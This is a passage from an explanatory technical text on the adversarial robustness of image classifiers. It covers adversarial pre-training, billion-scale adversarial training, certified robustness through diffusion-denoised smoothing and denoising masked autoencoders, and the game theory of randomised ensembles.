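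| Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial, with adversarial pre-training | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, but robust accuracy rose by 11.6 and 9.2 points. The network trained from scratch already resisted attacks on all its CIFAR-10 training images, so the improvement must have come from better generalisation to new images.

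In one variation, Hendrycks and colleagues froze the pre-trained network and adversarially trained only its last layer, which turns the earlier layers' features into class scores. Robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than after full adversarial training from scratch. The features were useful under attack even though they had never been adjusted to either dataset.

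Pre-training on ImageNet does not seem to help mainly by providing more pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes. ImageNet includes many dogs, birds and trucks, but removing 153 related classes lowered robust accuracy by only 1.04 points when the experiment was repeated with a smaller network. In Carmon and colleagues' self-training experiment, by contrast, random web pictures added almost nothing. The labels may explain the difference. In pre-training, a picture of a teapot has the correct label "teapot", whereas self-training has to assign it one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, all of them wrong.

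Pre-training gave substantial robustness when it used untargeted attacks, which may cause any error. It did not when it used targeted attacks, which push the network towards one chosen wrong class, or no attacks at all. Hendrycks and colleagues give no figures for the last two variants. Untargeted attacks are harder to resist because they can move an image towards whichever of the 999 wrong classes is nearest.

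The CIFAR-10 result held up fairly well under stronger attacks. Under a 100-step attack, robust accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, then ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points and reduced it to 52.9% on 1,000 images, a tenth of the test set. The network trained from scratch scored 45.8% under a weaker attack, 7.1 points lower. Robust self-training surpassed the pre-trained network later in 2019.

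Pre-training also made ordinary training less sensitive to wrong labels. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, from none to all of them. The average test error over this range was 28.7% for networks trained from scratch and 15.9% for pre-trained ones. Networks trained for a long time on wrong labels eventually memorise them, but a pre-trained network needs only brief fine-tuning. Since pseudo-labels are sometimes wrong, this result suggests that pre-training and self-training might work well together.

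### Adversarial training on a billion images

Because of its cost, adversarial training stayed mostly with small networks and datasets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, extended it to a network with a billion weights, five times as many as the previous largest, and to more than a billion images. Their networks are vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. The training framework, AdvXL, has two stages:

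1. Pre-train on images reduced to 112 by 112 pixels, using one-step attacks.
2. Fine-tune on images of 224 by 224 pixels, using three-step attacks, for a tenth as long or less.

An image in the first stage takes about an eighth as much computation as one in the second, because the smaller images have a quarter as many patches and a one-step attack halves the number of runs needed for each training step.

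In tests with a smaller network on ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, pre-training on reduced images took less compute than pre-training on full-size images and lowered robust accuracy under a twenty-step attack only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%. Using two or three attack steps in the first stage brought no improvement. Training with one-step attacks in both stages still gave 50.6%, whereas Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network became defenceless against multi-step attacks after one-step training at 8/255.

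The largest datasets consist of web pictures with captions instead of class labels. To train on these, Wang and colleagues used the text network from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. They froze the text network and trained a new image network to match each picture with its own caption. During training, the attack altered the picture to make this match worse.

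The largest network, trained on the largest dataset, reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. This was measured on 5,000 images with perturbations of up to 4/255. The network was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it also exceeded the best earlier ℓ∞-trained networks by 14.2 points under ℓ2 attacks and by 12.9 points under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes.

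### Pre-training and pseudo-labels together

Salman and colleagues applied pre-training to smoothed classifiers in the same year as Hendrycks and colleagues' work. They used SmoothAdv, their adversarial training for smoothed classifiers, first on the shrunken ImageNet and then for 30 passes through CIFAR-10. They also tried Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, both alone and together with pre-training. Each figure below is the certified accuracy of the best network at that ℓ2 radius:

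| Extra data for SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| Pre-training | 80% | 62% | 52% | 38% | 30% | 19% |
| Pseudo-labels | 80% | 63% | 52% | 40% | 29% | 19% |
| Both | 81% | 63% | 52% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

At radius 0.25, pre-training and pseudo-labels each added seven points, but the two together added only eight. At radius 1.0 and beyond, no combination added more than two points.

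Differences of a point or two mean little here because the four rows come from different searches over training settings, and Salman and colleagues chose the best network at each radius by its result on the test set. With pre-training alone, they tried up to eight noise vectors per image, but with pseudo-labels they always used one. The drop from 40% to 37% at radius 1.0 is therefore weak evidence that the two methods interfere.

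The overlap at small radii makes sense if both methods make up for the same shortage of training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, and each source adds at least half a million small photographs of ordinary objects. Once a network has learned from one source how such objects vary, it has less to learn from the other. The network's capacity may also have limited the gains, since the networks in all four rows have the same design. Uesato and colleagues had found that small networks could not make full use of a larger training set.

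The fading at larger radii is probably related to the noise. Of the noise levels that Salman and colleagues tried, only σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 are high enough to certify a radius of 1.0 with 100,000 noisy copies, and at σ = 0.5, 97.7% of the copies must agree. With more photographs, a network can learn what unusual cats look like, but it still cannot recover details that the noise has covered. Later methods have nevertheless certified more than 40% of images at radius 1.0.

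### Placing a denoiser before the classifier

Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier, including one made of two networks:

f(x + η) = classifier( denoiser(x + η) )

If the denoiser recovers the original image well enough, the classifier needs no training on noisy images and keeps much of its ordinary accuracy. The defender can also certify a classifier that is available only through queries. Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed this method, called denoised smoothing, in 2020. They trained their own denoisers, either to reproduce the pixels of the clean image or to make the classifier give the same answer as on the clean image. Training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's answer, a form of stability training, worked better. The system still certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for a classifier trained with Gaussian augmentation.

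Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with a public diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from training pictures x damaged as follows:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise with standard deviation 1

The timestep t sets the amount of damage. As t increases, α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0, so the picture fades and the noise grows. Randomised smoothing adds noise but does not fade the picture. Multiplying its noisy copy by √α_t produces an image of exactly the kind the diffusion model knows, provided that

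σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t

Each vote then takes four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the timestep whose α_t satisfies the equation, and multiply the noisy image by √α_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate.

These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise of σ = 0.25 on the usual scale, for example, becomes 0.5. The equation then gives α_t = 0.8, and the noisy image is multiplied by 0.894 before denoising.

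On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 552 million weights with BEiT, a vision transformer of 305 million weights that classifies 88.6% of unaltered images correctly on its own. Without further training, the combination certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and classified 82.8% of unaltered images correctly. At radius 3.0 it certified only 13.1%, about ten points fewer than the best earlier method.

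Carlini and colleagues suggest that when an image is very noisy, the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original. The number of samples also contributed to the low figure at radius 3.0. They certified each ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies, and at σ = 1.0, a radius of 3.0 allows at most three of these to be classified differently from the majority. With 100,000 copies, which Salman and colleagues used, the limit is about 10 per 10,000.

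Image generation normally takes hundreds of denoising steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that the classifier did better with a single step. Each of the usual steps adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original image. A single step leaves the image blurry but mostly faithful, whereas many steps produce a sharper image that may show a different object. A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoids this problem. It raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0, but it required 35 runs of the diffusion model for each noisy copy.

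A diffusion model used for one step is an ordinary denoiser, so its advantage over earlier denoisers must come from training. Carlini and colleagues trained several denoisers on CIFAR-10 and tested a classifier on images denoised at σ = 0.5. The classifier was right on 60.1% of the images when the denoiser had trained only at that noise level, 68.1% when it had trained at three levels, and 72.3% when it had trained on the standard full range. Training at other noise levels evidently helps even when the defence uses only one.

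Later work varies the same design. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) places a text-to-image model before CLIP and adapts the system with a few generated images, so it needs no training data from the task. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) guides the denoising over several steps. In its tests on 250 ImageNet images, increasing the number of votes from one to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. More votes make the answers more one-sided on easy images, which increases the certified radius on those images.

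The second network makes certification slower. On a modern graphics card, Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processed 825 images per second, so 100,000 noisy copies take about two minutes. Cohen and colleagues' single network took 15 seconds on an older card.

### Denoised images differ from clean ones

Part of the diffusion system's success on CIFAR-10 came from its classifier, a vision transformer pre-trained on about 13 million ImageNet pictures. Carlini and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned both classifiers on images that had been noised and then denoised:

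| Classifier behind the denoiser | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 only | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| The same, fine-tuned on denoised images | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Pre-trained vision transformer | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, fine-tuned on denoised images | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 classifier helped at least as much as switching to the larger, pre-trained transformer. The fine-tuned classifier used no outside data, and its certified accuracy was slightly higher than the transformer's at radii 0.75 and 1.0.

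Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain why the classifier needs this adjustment. The diffusion model works by estimating the noise and subtracting it, so any mistake in the estimate stays in the picture:

denoised image = clean image + σ · (true noise − estimated noise)

Both noise terms are measured in standard deviations. At σ = 0.5, an error of a fifth of a standard deviation shifts a pixel value by 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ. The classifier therefore must label images that differ from its training images, a problem known as covariate shift.

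Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune the classifier to handle the worst denoising mistakes as well as the typical ones that random denoised images contain. For each training image, they add random noise, denoise the result and use the gradient of the classifier's loss to change the noise slightly in the direction that raises the loss. They then denoise again and train the classifier on this harder image with its correct label. The search usually takes a single gradient step. Certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise, so the guarantee is unaffected.

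On CIFAR-10, they compared the three versions with the same classifier design:

| Classifier behind the denoiser | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuned with random noise | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned with chosen noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Choosing the noise made no difference at radius 0.25 and added about four to six percentage points at larger radii. These figures come from 500 test images, so each has a standard error of about two points. Denoising doesn't always help. On MNIST at radius 0.25, the new method certified 95.4% of images, while several methods without a denoiser certified about 99%.

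### Denoising masked autoencoders

A defender can avoid the separate denoiser by training the classifier itself to handle noise. *Denoising Masked Autoencoders Help Robust Classification* (Wu, Ye et al., 2022) does this with self-supervised pre-training. Its method, DMAE, adds noise of σ = 0.25 to each ImageNet picture, cuts the picture into 196 patches and hides three quarters of them. An encoder network turns the 49 visible patches into features, and a smaller decoder network uses the features to reconstruct the whole clean picture.

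The encoder has to learn what objects look like in order to fill in the hidden patches, and how to separate objects from noise in order to clean the visible ones. Because the decoder is small, most of this learning has to happen in the encoder. After pre-training, Wu and colleagues discarded the decoder, added a layer that produces class scores, and fine-tuned the result on noisy images with Jeong and Shin's consistency regularisation.

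DMAE pre-trains on the 1.28 million images in the labelled ImageNet training set and uses no others. Its 87-million-weight version has about a tenth as many weights as Carlini and colleagues' two networks combined. It certified slightly fewer images than they did at radius 0.5, but more at every larger radius. A version with 304 million weights certified more at every radius.

### The highest certified accuracies

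The table compares these systems on ImageNet. The first row gives the best result at each radius among the earlier methods that Carlini and colleagues listed:

| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method at each radius | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DMAE, 87 million weights (2022) | 69.6% | 57.9% | 47.8% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
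| DMAE, 304 million weights (2022) | 73.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned with chosen noise (2025) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues call the results in the last row a new state of the art, but their ImageNet table compares them only with other diffusion denoisers. They tested 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of more than four points. The large DMAE network from 2022 is within about two points of their results at every radius, so the two are effectively tied. The 2026 papers on smoothing discussed earlier mainly try to reduce the computation that certification needs, not to make it more accurate.

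No single method leads at every radius on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues' 2019 combination of pre-training and pseudo-labels still has the highest figure at radius 0.25, with 81%. Carlini and colleagues report only 74.9% for SmoothAdv at that radius, even with extra data, because their comparison excludes noise levels below σ = 0.25. Their own fine-tuned transformer reached 79.3% under the same restriction, and it leads at radius 0.5 with 65.5%. Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest figures at radii 0.75 and 1.0, with 54.6% and 46.6%.

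The guarantees still cover only small ℓ∞ perturbations. Covering a budget of 1/255 on ImageNet requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.5. Salman and colleagues certified 38.2% of images at that radius in 2019, and the best systems now certify a little over half. AdvXL's budget of 4/255 would require a radius of about 6.1, but even a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies of an image at σ = 1.0 certifies a radius of only 3.8, so there is no useful certificate to compare with AdvXL's 71.0% accuracy under attack.

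### Why does pre-training help?

Pre-training might help because it provides more varied data, produces better features, or makes larger networks practical. Network size cannot explain the early results, which came from comparing networks of the same design with and without pre-training. Hendrycks and colleagues found a gain of about 12 points under attack, and Salman and colleagues found a gain of seven points in certified accuracy at radius 0.25.

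Extra data alone was not enough, because Hendrycks and colleagues saw no substantial robustness when they pre-trained on the same photographs without attacks. DMAE suggests that extra data isn't necessary either, since it pre-trains only on images that the classifier would see anyway. This evidence is weaker, though, because some of DMAE's lead over older methods may come from its network. The older methods in the comparison mostly use a 26-million-weight network of a different design, and the comparison includes no transformer of equal size trained without the denoising task.

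The case for better features is stronger, as long as the pre-training task includes some kind of perturbation. Hendrycks and colleagues froze their adversarially pre-trained features, and the network remained about as robust as one adversarially trained from scratch. Features learned by removing noise also carry over to some extent. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained small classifiers on the frozen features of existing diffusion models and found meaningful robustness on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 without full adversarial training, though less than that of the best adversarially trained networks.

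More data is probably one way to obtain features that resist small changes to an image. This would explain why pre-training and pseudo-labels gave Salman and colleagues nearly the same improvement, and why combining them added so little. It also fits the small loss Hendrycks and colleagues saw after removing the related classes, because robust features learned from images of teapots may also help classify trucks.

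A larger network seems to help further once the training task is right. The larger of the two DMAE networks had certified accuracy four points higher at radius 0.5 and almost seven points higher at 1.0, with no new images, although it was also pre-trained for longer. AdvXL set its record with both a larger network and far more data, so it is unclear how much each contributed to its 11.4-point lead over the previous record.

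## When choosing a classifier at random helps

A smoothed classifier uses random noise, but its final answer is a vote, so it is nearly deterministic. In a randomised ensemble, the answer depends on which network the defender randomly draws. A random draw can protect better than the best network alone, but only if the networks are about equally robust and the attacker often cannot fool them with the same change.

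### Four constructions

Researchers use the words "randomised" and "ensemble" for four different constructions. In all four, the attacker knows every network's weights, the noise level and the probabilities of any random draw.

| Construction | How it answers a query | What the attacker cannot foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy network | Adds fresh noise to the input once and runs one network | The noise |
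| Smoothed classifier | Takes a majority vote over many noisy copies | The noise, which matters only when the vote is close |
| Randomised ensemble | Draws one member and runs it | The member |
| Averaged ensemble | Runs all members and averages their outputs | Nothing |

The noisy network and the smoothed classifier can behave differently on the same image. In an earlier example with σ = 0.25, an attacker's change left 63% of the noisy copies correctly classified. The noisy network gets that image wrong on 37% of queries, while the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over 1,000 copies, is almost always right. If 40% of the copies are classified correctly and the rest are all assigned to one other class, the smoothed classifier is almost always wrong, but the noisy network is right on 40% of queries.

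Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, proved a guarantee for the noisy network. For any change δ,

error under attack ≤ error without attack + 2Φ( ‖δ‖₂ / (2σ) ) − 1

At σ = 0.25, an attack of length 0.25 can add at most 38 percentage points to the average error, and one of length 0.5 can add at most 68. Unlike a certified radius, this bound does not guarantee that any particular image is safe.

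*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) treats the noisy network and the randomised ensemble as two ways of choosing a classifier at random. Each possible noise vector turns the network into a slightly different classifier, so adding noise amounts to drawing a member from an infinite ensemble.

### The attacker moves before the draw

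The benefit of a random draw comes from the order of events:

1. The defender publishes the members and the odds of drawing each one.
2. The attacker sees an image and its correct label, and chooses one change within the perturbation budget.
3. The defender draws a member, which labels the altered image.

The adversarial risk is the expected error in this game:

average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of P( the drawn member misclassifies x + δ ) ]

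The probability is inside the maximum because the attacker must choose δ before the draw.

Suppose one change to an image fools member 1, another fools member 2, and no single change fools both. The attacker always succeeds against either member alone, but only half the time if the defender picks one of the two at random with equal probability. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compare this to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the coins match. A player whose choice is predictable loses every round, but one who tosses the coin wins half of them.

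They measure this advantage for each image by the matching penny gap. The gap is the probability of drawing a member that some change could fool, minus the highest probability of drawing a member that any one change fools. In the example it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Averaged over all images, it gives the exact risk of any random draw:

risk of the draw = average risk of the members − average matching penny gap

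The average risk weights each member's risk by its probability of being drawn. If the attacker knew which member had been drawn before choosing a change to the input, the ensemble's risk would equal this average. Keeping the draw secret can lower the risk below the average. Drawing at random beats always using the best member only if this reduction is larger than the difference between the average risk and the best member's risk.

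Adversarial risk measures the error rate on a single query, which can make a randomly chosen classifier look safer than it is. If the attacker can submit the same altered image repeatedly and needs only one success, a defence that is wrong on that image half the time has a 97% chance of failing at least once in five attempts. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating an attack on it gains the attacker nothing.

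### Can a random draw beat every deterministic classifier?

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues made the strongest claim for random choice. They proved that any deterministic classifier has a higher risk under attack than some random mixture of two classifiers. Their theorem assumes that there are two classes, that inputs of both classes can occur anywhere, and that the attacker does not randomise. The attacker also incurs a penalty, which is either a fixed amount λ for each altered input or proportional to the length of the change.

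When the attacker incurs a fixed penalty for each input it moves, the best attack moves only the inputs near the decision boundary, taking them across it. A strip on each side of the boundary then contains only inputs from the other side's class, so the defender's best response is to swap the labels in the two strips. This defeats the attack, and the attacker has to find a new one. The cycle never ends, so the game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies. For any choice of classifier and attack, at least one player would want to change.

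The theorem concerns a mixture of the original classifier and the best reply to the attack on it. Pinot and colleagues illustrate this with a small drawing in which eight attacks succeed against the original classifier and seven succeed after adversarial training. With an even mixture, two of the original eight attacks still always succeed, the other six succeed half the time, and three new attacks also succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

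Suppose the defender uses the original classifier with probability α greater than both λ and 1 − λ. An attack that fools only the other classifier then succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than the penalty λ for attacking, so the attacker has no reason to try it. Attacks on the original classifier may still be worthwhile, but they succeed less often. For example, with λ = 0.1 and α = 0.95, such an attack scores 0.85 after the penalty, compared with 0.90 when the defender always uses the original classifier.

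The penalty λ on the attacker limits the improvement. A classifier that the defender draws with probability 1 − α can lower the risk by at most 1 − α, and the theorem requires 1 − α to be less than λ. The guaranteed improvement therefore approaches zero as λ does. The usual benchmarks impose no penalty and let the attacker alter every image up to the perturbation budget. Pinot and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic, because a real one has limited computation and wants to avoid detection.

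In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) removed the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. In their small example, each input is a number that the attacker can move by up to 1. Half of the inputs are at 0 and belong to class −1. The other half belong to class +1 and are split equally between −1 and +1. One classifier outputs +1 only for inputs below −0.5, and the other only for inputs above 0.5.

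Each classifier alone has an adversarial risk of 1, because the attacker can make it misclassify every input. Choosing between them with equal probability lowers the risk to 3/4, because the attacker can move an input at 0 left to fool one classifier or right to fool the other, but not both. If the attacker always moved these inputs right, the defender could reduce the risk to 1/2 by using only the classifier that answers +1 only on the left. The attacker can prevent this by moving them left or right with equal probability. If only these two classifiers are available, neither side can then do better by changing only its own strategy.

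Meunier and colleagues proved that this kind of balance is general. For the best mixture the defender can build,

lowest risk against an attacker who knows the mixture = highest risk an attacker can force without knowing the classifier

A defender who has found the best mixture therefore loses nothing by publishing it. The theorem needs only mild conditions on the loss, which hold for the error rate of ordinary neural networks. The equality implies that there are strategies as close to an equilibrium as desired, and that an exact equilibrium exists if the set of classifiers is finite. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the result to a closely related game. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) restricts both players to fixed lists of attacks and defences, which makes the game small enough to solve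 by linear programming, but the solution is optimal only against the attacks on the list.

An equilibrium doesn't imply that the defender needs randomness. In Meunier and colleagues' example, choosing at random between the two given classifiers has a risk of 3/4, which is lower than the risk of either one alone, but a classifier that always answers −1 has a risk of 1/2. In their experiment with clusters of points in a plane, the best mixture of ten straight-line classifiers beat the best single one whenever the ℓ2 budget was larger than 2, but the comparison didn't include classifiers with curved boundaries.

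### An equally good deterministic classifier

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that with two classes, for any random classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. To see why, let q(x) be the probability that the random classifier outputs class 1 on input x. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that outputs class 1 when q(x) is greater than t.

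Suppose an input belongs to class 1 and the attacker can reduce q to 0.3 but no further. The random classifier is then wrong with probability 0.7. This change is also the worst one for every threshold classifier, and it fools the 70% of them with t of at least 0.3. The same reasoning applies to inputs of the other class. The random classifier's risk therefore equals the average risk over all thresholds, and at least one threshold does no worse than the average.

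For a randomised ensemble, the threshold classifier is a weighted vote of the members. For a noisy network, it is a smoothed classifier that may require a share of the vote other than one half. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to remove the randomness from classifiers that add noise to the input, while keeping their performance.

The deterministic replacement may lie outside the family of classifiers the defender started with. In another example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, half of the data sits at one point of class 1, and the rest is split evenly among three points of class 0. No straight-line classifier has a risk below 1/3. Two of them have a risk of exactly 1/3, and choosing between those two with equal probability gives a risk of 1/4. The defender could instead answer "class 1" only when both classifiers do. This rule fails only at points where a single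 change fools both classifiers. Given the risks above, there can be at most one such point, so the rule's risk is at most 1/6. Its boundary has a corner, so no single straight line can reproduce it.

If a family of two-class classifiers contains every "both" and "either" combination of its members, a random draw from it cannot beat the best single classifier. The straight-line classifiers and a set of five trained networks each lack some of these combinations, so a random draw can beat every classifier in the family. A weighted vote might do even better, but it runs every member on each query. The draw runs only one, so with five members it needs a fifth of the computation.

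The threshold argument works only for two classes. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use ideas from graph theory to study problems with more than two classes and data concentrated on separate points. They conclude that randomness can be crucial in such problems.

Three classes are enough to show the difference. Suppose the data consist of one input from each of classes A, B and C, all equally likely, at the corners of an equilateral triangle whose sides are 1.9 times the attacker's ℓ2 budget. An attacker can move any two of the inputs to the point halfway between them, but no point is within reach of all three. At each halfway point, a deterministic classifier can be right for only one of the two classes, so it can protect at most one of the three inputs, and its risk is at least 2/3.

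In another example, one member assigns the overlap between A and B to A, the overlap between B and C to B, and the overlap between C and A to C. The other member makes the opposite choice in each overlap. An attacker can fool each member on every input, so each has a risk of 1. But no single change to an input fools both, so choosing between them with equal probability has a risk of 1/2, which no deterministic classifier can match. It isn't clear how often real photographs are arranged in this way.

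### Two members

A defender with two trained networks needs to know whether choosing between them at random works better than always using the better one. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives a complete answer, which holds for any classifiers, data and number of classes, and for any closed and bounded set of allowed changes to the input.

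Every image falls into one of five groups. If the defender draws member 1 with probability α, the attacker's chance of success in each group is as follows:

| What the attacker can do | Share of images | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but never both with the same change | P | the larger of α and 1 − α |
| Fool both with the same change | b | 1 |
| Fool only member 1 | s₁ | α |
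| Fool only member 2 | s₂ | 1 − α |
| Fool neither | the rest | 0 |

The members' own adversarial risks are η₁ = P + b + s₁ and η₂ = P + b + s₂. The risk of the draw is

η(α) = P · max(α, 1 − α) + b + s₁α + s₂(1 − α)

Plotted against α, this is two straight lines that meet at α = 1/2. Since s₁ − s₂ = η₁ − η₂, the slope is η₁ − η₂ − P to the left of the meeting point and η₁ − η₂ + P to the right. If P is greater than |η₁ − η₂|, the risk falls up to α = 1/2 and rises after it, so even odds are best. They give

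η(1/2) = ½ (η₁ + η₂ − P)

If P is smaller than |η₁ − η₂|, the line slopes the same way throughout, and the defender does best by always using the better member. If P equals |η₁ − η₂|, an even draw does only as well as always using the better member. A draw with uneven odds is never the only best choice.

Two cases with P = 0.2 show how much the balance between the members matters:

| η₁ | η₂ | Difference | Risk of an even draw | Risk of the better member | Effect of drawing |
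|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Gain of 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.45 | Loss of 0.025 |

In the second case, giving the better member more weight reduces the loss but never turns it into a gain. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, the risk is 0.455. When choosing at random does help, it lowers the risk by (P − |η₁ − η₂|)/2 compared with the better member alone. Even if the members are equally robust, a P of 0.2 therefore lowers the risk by only 0.1.

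P also has an upper limit, because it counts only images on which the attacker can fool each member. It can't be larger than the smaller of the two risks, so no draw between two members can have a risk below

min{ ½ · max(η₁, η₂), min(η₁, η₂) }

For two members with risks of 0.5, the limit is 0.25. For risks of 0.45 and 0.70 it is 0.35, so choosing between those members at random could have helped if P had been large enough. If one member's risk is more than double the other's, choosing at random doesn't help for any value of P. A member with no robustness, such as the second one in Pinot and colleagues' boosted defence, can help only if the other member's risk is above 0.5.

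### More than two members

The risk can be calculated the same way for any number of members. For each image, there are groups of members that a single change can fool. The attacker picks the group with the highest total probability of being chosen, and the risk is the average of those totals over all images. This average is a convex, piecewise linear function of the probabilities, so any probabilities that a small adjustment cannot improve are the best possible.

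With three members, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the best odds are always among ten candidates:

- one member alone (three choices)
- an even draw between two members (three choices)
- one member with probability 1/2 and the others with 1/4 each (three choices)
- an even draw among all three

The uneven odds of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 are useful when two members share a weakness. Suppose that on half of the images, one change fools member 1 and another fools both members 2 and 3. On the other half, nothing fools member 1, one change fools member 2, and a different one fools member 3. The members' risks are then 0.5, 1 and 1. Choosing between member 1 and either of the others with equal odds gives a risk of 0.5, the same as member 1 alone. Choosing member 1 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time reduces the risk to 0.375. Adding two members can therefore reduce the risk even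 when an attacker can fool each of them on every image and adding just one of them would not help.

For M members with risks in increasing order, η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, the risk of any draw satisfies

min over k of ( η_k / k ) ≤ risk ≤ η_M

An ensemble of four members, each with a risk of 0.5, could at best have a risk of 0.5/4 = 0.125, and only if no change fooled two of them at once. The individual risks alone cannot give a tighter bound in either direction. Dbouk and Shanbhag suggest as a rule of thumb that the risk of member m + 1 should be at most 1 + 1/m times that of member m. Under this rule, the second member may have up to twice the risk of the first, and the fifth up to 1.25 times the risk of the fourth.

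The upper bound means that a random draw never does worse than its worst member, a guarantee that an averaged ensemble lacks. Suppose there are two images and two classes, and the attacker can fool member 1 only on the first image and member 2 only on the second. Each member has a risk of 0.5, and so does any random draw between them. If the fooled member gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9 and the other member gives the right class only 0.6, the wrong class has the higher average on both images, so the averaged ensemble has a risk of 1. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that this does not make averaged ensembles more vulnerable in general.

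Listing the candidates soon becomes impractical with more than three members. Meunier and colleagues instead find the odds step by step, as do Dbouk and Shanbhag. Both groups attack the current mixture on the training images, count how often the resulting changes fool each member, and lower the odds of choosing the members fooled most often. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that their version converges to the best odds if the attack always finds the worst change. Real attacks sometimes miss it, so the defender may choose poor odds and underestimate the risk.

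### Why the same change often fools several networks

In practice P is usually small, because adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Goodfellow and colleagues also attributed this to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, so similar changes to the input make them misclassify.

The earlier linear example shows how this affects P. An attacker who matched every shift to the sign of its weight could move that classifier's weighted sum by 307 units, even with shifts a tenth of the original size. If we add a second classifier of the same kind, and every picture is equally far from both classifiers' boundaries, an attacker trying to fool both can use only the values whose weights have the same sign in each, because shifting any other value helps against one classifier but hurts against the other.

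| Weights with the same sign | Farthest distance at which one change fools both | Pictures that count towards P |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 307 units | None |
| 75% | 230 units | Those between 230 and 307 units away |
| 50% | 154 units | Those between 154 and 307 units away |

Even when the two sets of weights are unrelated (50% agreement), a single change fools both classifiers on every picture within 154 units. A larger budget extends this range too, so unrelated classifiers don't guarantee a large P.

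Two features of the game make it even easier to fool both members with a single change. The members can give different wrong labels, because the attacker only needs each of them to be wrong. Images that both members already misclassify also count as fooling both, because the attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged.

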